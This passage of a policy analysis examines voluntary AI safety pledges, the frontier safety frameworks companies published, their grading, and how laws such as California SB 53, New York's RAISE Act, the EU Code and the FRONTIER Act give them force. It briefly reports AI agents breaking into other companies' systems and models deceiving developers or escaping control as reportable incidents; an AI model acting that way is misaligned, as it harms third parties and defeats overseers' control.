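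Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, cite the same December count and note that it leaves eight signatories without a framework. METR lists six that had published nothing resembling one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither, because the Seoul commitment is to a plan for managing severe risks. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and five from other countries.

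So 60% of the signatories eventually published a framework, which was the simplest thing they had promised to do. The pledge cannot account for all 12 frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind published one in the month of the Seoul summit, and Magic did so months before it signed. But seven more companies published frameworks between September 2024 and roughly the deadline. Some of them may also have been preparing for laws that would require one. Even so, the cluster around the deadline is probably the best evidence that an AI pledge has changed what companies do, at least when it comes to publishing.

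The frameworks' contents are patchier, even on risk thresholds and the promise to stop. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On this stricter count, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had written down what they promised in Seoul.

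The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also found poor compliance just after the deadline. It reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. METR records only whether a framework contains a given element, which may be why Meta does well in METR's assessment and badly in the Midas Project's.

### Grading the frameworks

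A framework can contain every required element and still commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 frameworks for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

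The companies' scores are low, but the criteria are demanding. They come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. One of the co-authors had also helped to develop the benchmark. Readers who doubt that AI companies should already meet the standards of nuclear operators can reasonably discount the absolute scores.

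A comparison among the companies themselves is harder to dismiss. Stelling and colleagues combined the best mark any company had achieved on each criterion and got 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying the best parts of its competitors' frameworks. The largest gap was in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The combined best marks there came to 75%, while the median was 20%. Much of the improvement would need no new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, which companies in other industries have long had.

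The frameworks are weakest in the parts an outsider would need to show that a company had broken its promise. No company scored as much as 25% for defining its risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several also judge their risks relative to those of competitors' models. If every company did this, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

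Anthropic's 34% here is consistent with its 80% for the White House commitments because the scores measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate public evidence that a company had done something it promised, whereas SaferAI compared the text of a policy with the practice of much older industries. Neither team inspected a company from the inside. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what its company does, and that they graded the presence of commitments rather than their quality.

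### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the top-graded framework, removed one of its most important promises from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Zhang and colleagues report. It had promised to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, much like the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford had described a year earlier.

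METR had worked with Anthropic on the first version of the policy. METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society is "not prepared for the potential catastrophic risks posed by AI". He worried that without clear thresholds, risk could grow so gradually that no single step would prompt anyone to stop.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and it is debatable whether its new policy breaks them. It promised not to develop or deploy a model above its risk threshold, with no exception for when rivals carry on regardless. Read literally, that promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that no longer commits Anthropic to stopping when safeguards fall short. But the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds and change its approach if it publicly explains why, which Anthropic did. Anthropic could also argue that it hasn't broken the promise unless it builds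 a model whose risk it considers intolerable and continues anyway.

This defence is probably good enough to rebut a charge of breach, but it means the promise bound Anthropic to very little. Anthropic would decide whether a risk was intolerable, and outsiders might never learn that the question had come up. For anyone pursuing the ratchet strategy, the episode shows how easily a company can weaken a pledge before it has legal force. It also shows that being specific can expose a company to criticism. People noticed the change because Anthropic had said plainly in its earlier policy that it would pause. A company that says in its framework only that it "may consider" pausing avoids such criticism because it has no comparable commitment to withdraw.

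Frequent revisions make this kind of slippage hard to track. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, so SaferAI's December 2025 grade for Anthropic is already out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that other frameworks had also become weaker or less specific over time, often without a list of changes or a justification. Without these, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

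### Looking for recoupling

Evidence of recoupling, where what a company does comes to match what it pledged, would be a change in practice that followed a pledge, required the company to give something up and could be confirmed by someone outside it. A longer framework or a new web page about existing work wouldn't be enough. Extending a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find flaws) to cover dangerous model behaviour would be better evidence, because outside researchers can try to claim the reward. Delaying a launch because a model had failed a test in the company's framework would be better still.

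The closest case to recoupling, in which a policy adopted for show later takes real effect, happened at Anthropic in May 2025. As Zhang and colleagues recount, the company could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the model with the stricter protections the policy prescribed for that threshold, which were tighter security for the weights and stronger defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The voluntary policy seems to have governed a real product decision, although there is no sign that it had previously been just for show, and the account comes from the company. Nine months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Unlike the protections it applied in 2025, a pause would have prevented it from releasing the model.

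Scores alone can't show that a pledge caused a change. Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, without a baseline from before July 2023 or a comparison with companies that never signed. Suppose signatories' scores had risen from 40% to 55% over two years, while the scores of similar companies that never signed rose from 35% to 47%. The pledge could then explain about three points of the 15-point rise, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether they had changed their behavior. Companies would be tempted to credit the pledge with work they had already planned, but dated reports would at least give outsiders something to compare.

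There is little evidence that scores rise after outside scrutiny. Nvidia published its framework after METR listed it among the companies without one, and xAI replaced its draft with a finished document. Either company might have done so without the attention, and six others on the same list had still not published a framework.

In mid-2024, Transformer reported that OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks and other important safety concerns. By the end of that year, Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for rewarding outside reports, and Google and Meta half marks. The companies may have widened their programmes, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a gentler standard. Scoring companies repeatedly with the same rubric would settle such questions.

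That would also be a sensible way to check the 2026 accord. All six signatories have published frameworks, which SaferAI graded less than a year before they signed. SaferAI's criteria include internal audit, external audit and board oversight, which closely match three of the accord's four layers. If the next grades show no improvement on these points, it will be hard to argue that the accord has changed much. Even if the grades improve, the auditors' findings will matter more than the fact that companies appointed them.

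## How a voluntary pledge can acquire legal force

None of the three pledges carries a penalty, so any legal force has to come from an existing law that applies to the pledge or a new law that codifies it. Using an existing law is quicker, but it works best against precise promises that customers might rely on.

### Broken promises as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set out in a 1983 policy statement what it has to show to prove deception:

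1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

Suppose a company's frontier safety framework states that it tests every flagship model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company then releases one without the test and leaves the statement on its website. The first element is easy to prove because the statement is false, and the second because "every flagship model" leaves a reasonable reader little doubt. The company would probably fight hardest over the third, materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims are material,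 but the company could reply that someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework has never heard of its framework. That reply would be weaker if the company had advertised the framework, or if a hospital had asked to see it before buying.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits misleading statements, and a company doesn't mislead anyone merely by changing its mind. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it announced the change and published the new policy, so customers could no longer be misled about what the policy contained. A company runs a much greater risk if it quietly stops keeping a promise that it still publishes. Section 5 therefore gives a company little reason to keep a pledge if it is willing to say openly that it is dropping it.

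The usual remedy is also mild at first. Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company agrees to stop misrepresenting what it does. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers in court. A company that breaks the consent order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

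Facebook's privacy promises on its website became a binding duty through an FTC order. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. This penalty came seven years after the order, and the outside assessments had not prevented the conduct that led to it.

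A similar order against an AI company could impose the independent audit that the 2026 accord only recommends. The FTC would first need a false statement, and few statements in the accord could qualify. A company that says it "believes" it "should" have an external auditor is expressing an opinion, which is deceptive only if the company doesn't hold it or if it implies facts that aren't true. Phrases like "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found throughout the frameworks, are nearly as hard to challenge. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a threshold is firmer, but the FTC would have to show that the company deployed a model after judging its risk intolerable. The FTC would have a much better case against a false claim about a plain fact, such as who can access a model's weights.

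State law can reach further. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which consumer protection law can regulate, even though Nike had made it in press releases and letters. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. A pledge signed at a summit is similar in that a company makes it to the public, whether or not customers notice.

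### The FTC investigation of 2026

The FTC has begun investigating frontier AI companies under this law. On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord was signed, a senior official confirmed a broad inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make top executives testify.

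The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which would require comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. Neither account reports that the agency is examining the pledges or the safety frameworks. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes a heavy focus on whether the companies took reasonable precautions. That would fit Section 5's other ban, on unfair practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to them or to competition don't outweigh. An unfairness case doesn't require a promise, so the FTC could win one without showing that a pledge is enforceable.

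On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If they win, the case would confirm that courts will test an AI company's safety claims against the facts, although claims about how a chatbot treats children matter to its users far more obviously than claims about biological weapons do.

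### Pledges and reasonable care

Someone harmed by an AI system could also sue the developer for negligence. The claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A pledge mainly affects whether the developer is found to have taken reasonable care, because courts look at what others in an industry do when deciding what is reasonable.

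An industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the matter. In the best-known American case on the subject, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a gale in 1928. Working radio receivers would have let their crews hear the storm warnings. Most tug owners had not yet fitted radios, but the appeals court still held the owners of these two tugs liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. A developer without a framework would have to explain why 12 of its competitors published one. If a developer has a poor framework, it can point out that the others are poor too, but a court may decide that they all fell short.

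The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later put the idea into a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the chance of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a set of tests costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.6%. The tests would avoid an expected $4 million in losses, so skipping them would be careless. A pledge can help a claimant argue about both the cost of the tests and the expected loss. If several competitors run the tests, the developer will find it hard to argue that they cost too much. If the developer's own framework lists cyberattacks among the dangers of its models, it will struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen one.

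American courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety policy, but they usually don't treat the breach as proof of negligence, because that would give companies a reason to keep their policies modest. A negligence claim also requires that harm has already happened, so it is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. Causation is hard to prove too, especially when a criminal has misused a model and the developer can blame the criminal.

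The case of the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 is simpler because no outside criminal was involved. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. These bills would remove some of the remaining doubt about liability.

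### From a promise to publish to a duty to comply

Legislators have copied the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework more faithfully than any other. California turned it into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

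The duty to comply is the most important change from the Seoul text. The company still writes its own rules, but California's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time the company violates them. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, so the attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement mattered to a customer, which would have been the hardest part of an FTC case. The company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it may respond to the threat of penalties by writing a vaguer one.

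New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended. The state completed the amendments in early 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

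Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first draft of a federal bill appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal bill's sponsors group SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

This sequence can fail even with a Republican sponsor in a Republican state, as it did in Utah. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan. It cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but then the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill". The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

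The European Union instead attached a voluntary code to a binding law. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest have to show compliance some other way.

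Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Code therefore requires less publication than the Seoul promise did, but it gives a regulator the full document. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

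The difference in penalties matters because the last step of the ratchet strategy requires breaking the promise to cost more than keeping it. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European penalty is $600 million. One violation of SB 53 would cost the same company at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its turnover. If it expected to gain even a few million dollars by releasing a model a week early, it could treat the Californian penalty as a business expense, unless it feared the publicity or being penalized for many separate violations.

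### What became of the promise to stop

In Seoul the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold they had set. That promise has gained much less legal force in the United States.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, also by Wiener, has no such ban. It requires a developer's safety framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't dictate the decision. If the framework includes a promise to stop, the company has to keep it, at least until it publishes a new version.

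The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments that Hochul negotiated removed the ban and lowered the penalties.

The promise survived in Europe, where signatories of the Code undertake to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. As in Seoul, each company writes its own test for what is acceptable, but now it has to justify that test to a regulator, which can ask for evidence and ultimately restrict or recall the model under the Act. The weak point is that signing is voluntary. Meta, which had made the promise in Seoul, refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond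 the Act.

The table traces both promises through the main texts. It includes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as introduced in July 2026.

| Text | Publish a framework | Comply with it | Stop above a risk threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Promised | Promised, at the company's own threshold | None |
| California SB 53, in force January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
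| New York RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No; the final amendments removed a ban on deployment | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, fines from August 2026 | To the regulator, with a public summary where needed | Yes, for signatories | Yes, for signatories, by the company's own test | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No general duty; the government can order a stop | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order |

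Publishing a document takes little effort, and most of the leading companies had already done it, so a law that required it faced limited resistance. A duty to stop could force a company to give up a whole product. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is too much. The companies reserved that decision for themselves in Seoul, and American state legislators have so far left it to them.

### Did the pledges cause the laws?

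The Seoul commitments could have influenced the Code, but not the EU's AI Act itself. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the EU's member states gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies' commitments were announced in Seoul. Drafting of the Code began that autumn. The Act required the drafters to take account of international approaches, and the Code's framework, risk tiers and rule about when to proceed all resemble the Seoul text. But several companies had published frameworks before Seoul, so the drafters could have borrowed the idea directly from those companies.

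California's drafting history is more helpful to supporters of the pledges. In SB 53's findings, the legislature credits the major developers with voluntarily making it an industry best practice to publish frameworks. It then says that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail, and concludes that reporting has to be mandatory. This closely follows the sequence Wildeford described, in which a voluntary practice spreads, proves inadequate and becomes law.

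Other parts of the history suggest that Seoul played a smaller role. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and it already required a written safety protocol. SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the framework provisions that July, after an expert group convened by Newsom had recommended more transparency. The demand for a law came from legislators who had wanted one before the pledge existed, and the companies' practice gave them a text that the governor would sign.

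New York and Illinois are further removed still. New York's final text follows California's, so any influence from Seoul probably arrived through Sacramento.

The evidence does little to show whether accepting a pledge raises the chance of a law (q compared with p in the earlier inequality). It better supports the claim that a pledge shapes what the law contains. Legislators who copy practices already in use are less likely to write an unworkable law, but they may copy only the parts that companies already find comfortable. American states did roughly this when they kept the duty to publish and dropped the duty to stop.

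Proposed laws can also influence voluntary pledges. In June 2026, a discussion draft of the federal bill called for outside audits of the largest developers twice a year (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House accord, with its external auditor, came almost four months later. If an audit law passes, its supporters can say it codifies the accord, even though the legislative proposal came first.

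### An executive order and its revocation

The White House commitments of July 2023 acquired some legal force within months but later lost it. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, share the results of their red-teaming, and describe how they protected the model's weights. The companies had promised versions of these measures in July. The order made the reports compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry.

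President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required the reports at regular intervals, but had not finished it by then. A president can issue an executive order quickly because it doesn't need a vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily, so an order can't be relied on to keep a commitment in place after an election.

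SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all later adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

In June 2026 the federal government again asked for voluntary cooperation, when Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Lau and colleagues point out that the order, though formally voluntary, went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. In the same month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, then lifted the controls a few weeks later. The government therefore already had legal means of stopping a model that didn't depend on any pledge, but it lacked a settled procedure for using them.

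State statutes are harder to undo than an executive order, but they too face federal challenges. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that neither measure is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. A challenge can still succeed without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, an earlier law with a different focus from SB 53, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before a court decided the case.

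### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July text includes the same basic duty as SB 53. Large developers would have to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The bill adds two provisions that SB 53 lacks. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by writing an empty one. An independent auditor would check every year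 whether the company had followed its framework, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time. The organisation would assess whether the measures ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is looser than the Seoul text's, which treated a risk above the threshold as intolerable however useful the model might be.

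The bill revives the idea of stopping, but gives that power to the government. If the assessor finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Other federal officials would lose the power to restrict a model on these grounds, which would make it harder to use other legal powers haphazardly, as happened in June.

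The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable safety incident in the July bill require no actual harm. One of them is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Such reports would give outsiders the evidence they have lacked for checking whether companies keep their pledges. The post also welcomes the shortening of the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

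Most of the argument over the bill has been about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The June draft would have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI models for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because of that clause. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he argued for fixing it. The July bill narrowed the clause to new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's press release, carried by Capitol Releases, then quoted Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

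Even the narrower clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. For the ratchet strategy, this would have meant trading the three states' versions of the duty to publish and comply, and their freedom to tighten them, for a national duty with auditors and larger penalties.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version. It would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Companies would have to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, and submit to audits of it. The full text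 had not appeared by the end of November.

A floor suits the ratchet strategy better than a ceiling because any state can still move first and Congress can catch up later. But a floor may lose votes. Industry groups support a federal law largely because it would replace differing state rules with one, and a floor leaves those differences in place wherever a state is stricter. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws is "more protective" when, for example, one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other a larger fine. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

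### Anthropic's draft and the new Congress

Anthropic has sent members of Congress a bill of its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that borrows language from California's laws. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review each company regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

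The two proposals differ most on who can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a model stopped and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington first, and no other agency could suspend a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

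Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, partly because it could not rely on its competitors to stop as well. The draft law would address that problem by binding every developer. But it would apply only in emergencies, whereas the old promise would have applied whenever Anthropic's safeguards fell short, before anyone had to prove that a disaster was near. The draft would therefore restore only part of the promise, though a judge's order would be far harder to withdraw than a company's pledge.

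Neither proposal was law at the start of December 2026. Obernolte had hoped to combine the FRONTIER Act with other AI bills for a floor vote that month, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress will be more sympathetic. Democrats won both chambers in November, and an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but four short of the 60 votes the Senate usually needs to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if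 everyone voted. A federal law before 2029 therefore depends on Republican votes, and probably on Trump, who praised the companies for policing themselves.

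## How the prospect of tightening changes what companies sign

The ratchet strategy depends on commitments being tightened later, but a company that expects this may promise less to begin with. California has already turned the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a legal duty, so any company drafting a new promise has to consider that legislators might copy it into law or fine the company for breaking it.

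### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in Soviet planning. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how a factory that met or beat its target got a higher one for later years, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort. Economists call holding back for this reason the ratchet effect. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models the manager's choice as a trade-off between higher rewards now and more ambitious targets later.

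Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, worked out when a firm will hide its ability. In their model, a planner deals with a firm for two periods without knowing how productive it is. A productive firm can copy the low output of an unproductive one. This costs it some profit in the first period, an amount A, but the planner may then offer easier terms in the second, which are worth G. If the firm values next period's money at a fraction δ of today's, it hides when

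A < δG.

G depends on how firmly the planner believes the disguise, so there is also a middle range in which the firm hides only some of the time. The planner in this model doesn't commit in advance to how it will revise the terms. Freixas and colleagues thought this was usual in practice, and legislators are in much the same position, since they can't bind their successors.

Suppose an AI developer releases one model a year and can promise to run either four or ten safety tests on each, at $500,000 a test. The promise earns it goodwill from customers and officials. In the second year, the legislature makes the promised number of tests the legal minimum, and the company no longer gets credit for running them.

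| | Promise 4 tests | Promise 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: value of goodwill | $6 million | $11 million |
| Year 1: cost of tests | $2 million | $5 million |
| Year 2: cost of obeying the law | $2 million | $5 million |
| Total gain over two years | $2 million | $1 million |

If no law were coming, the developer would promise ten tests, because that gains it $6 million in the first year and promising four gains it only $4 million. With a law coming, it does better over two years by promising four, since it gives up $2 million (A) to save $3 million (G). The legislature sees a promise of four tests, requires four, and never learns that the developer could have afforded ten.

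The size of the effect depends on how likely the law seems. If the developer puts the chance at r, and can choose again if no law arrives, ten tests is still the better promise as long as 3r is less than 2, so the developer would promise less only if the chance exceeded two in three. Vague talk of legislation therefore does little to weaken the pledge in this example, but a bill that is about to pass could weaken it a lot.

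The example leaves out competitors. A legal minimum of ten tests would bind them too, and if they found testing harder, the developer might win business from them. An extra $2 million from that business in the second year would raise the total for ten tests to $3 million and reverse the choice. Such an advantage may help explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, including its monetary penalties, when it already had a detailed framework that the law could hold it to.

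*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment on firms and workers in which competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. The result is less reassuring for AI because the competition was in the labour market, where workers can turn to other employers if one raises its demands. An AI company would need a similar choice of governments, and few large developers could afford to leave both California and Europe.

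### Whether frameworks thinned as the laws approached

SB 53 is more like a Soviet plan than most statutes are, because it holds each company to its own framework. Every extra promise a company makes there gives the state another possible reason to fine it. An ordinary safety law sets one minimum for everybody, so a single company's promise hardly affects it.

The incentive to hedge is probably small in California, though, because the fines are low. If a company has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking a promise, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $50,000. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a 5% chance of the maximum European fine is an expected penalty of $30 million. Companies might therefore use their most cautious wording in the frameworks they send to the EU's AI Office, which they don't have to publish in full.

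The best evidence on the public frameworks comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of seven companies' frameworks across twelve revisions. Zhu recorded whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker, for example because "will" had changed to "may" or a named item had been dropped from a list. About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This percentage excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added.

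If companies were weakening their frameworks because of SB 53, the share of weakenings should have risen after July 2025, when a duty to publish and follow a framework was added to the bill. Regrouping Zhu's counts around that date gives a rough test.

| Date of the new version | Revisions | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Commitments strengthened | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
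| Before July 2025 | 3 | 78 | 12 | 87% |
| July to December 2025 | 3 | 35 | 20 | 64% |
| 2026, with SB 53 in force | 6 | 117 | 45 | 72% |

The share was highest before the duty existed, so the counts don't support the ratchet effect, but they don't rule it out either. Nearly all the early changes come from one Anthropic revision and one OpenAI revision, and California had already debated a similar duty in SB 1047 in 2024, so companies faced the prospect of a law even in the early period. Zhu's coding also relied heavily on Claude, which Anthropic makes, and no other person coded the changes independently.

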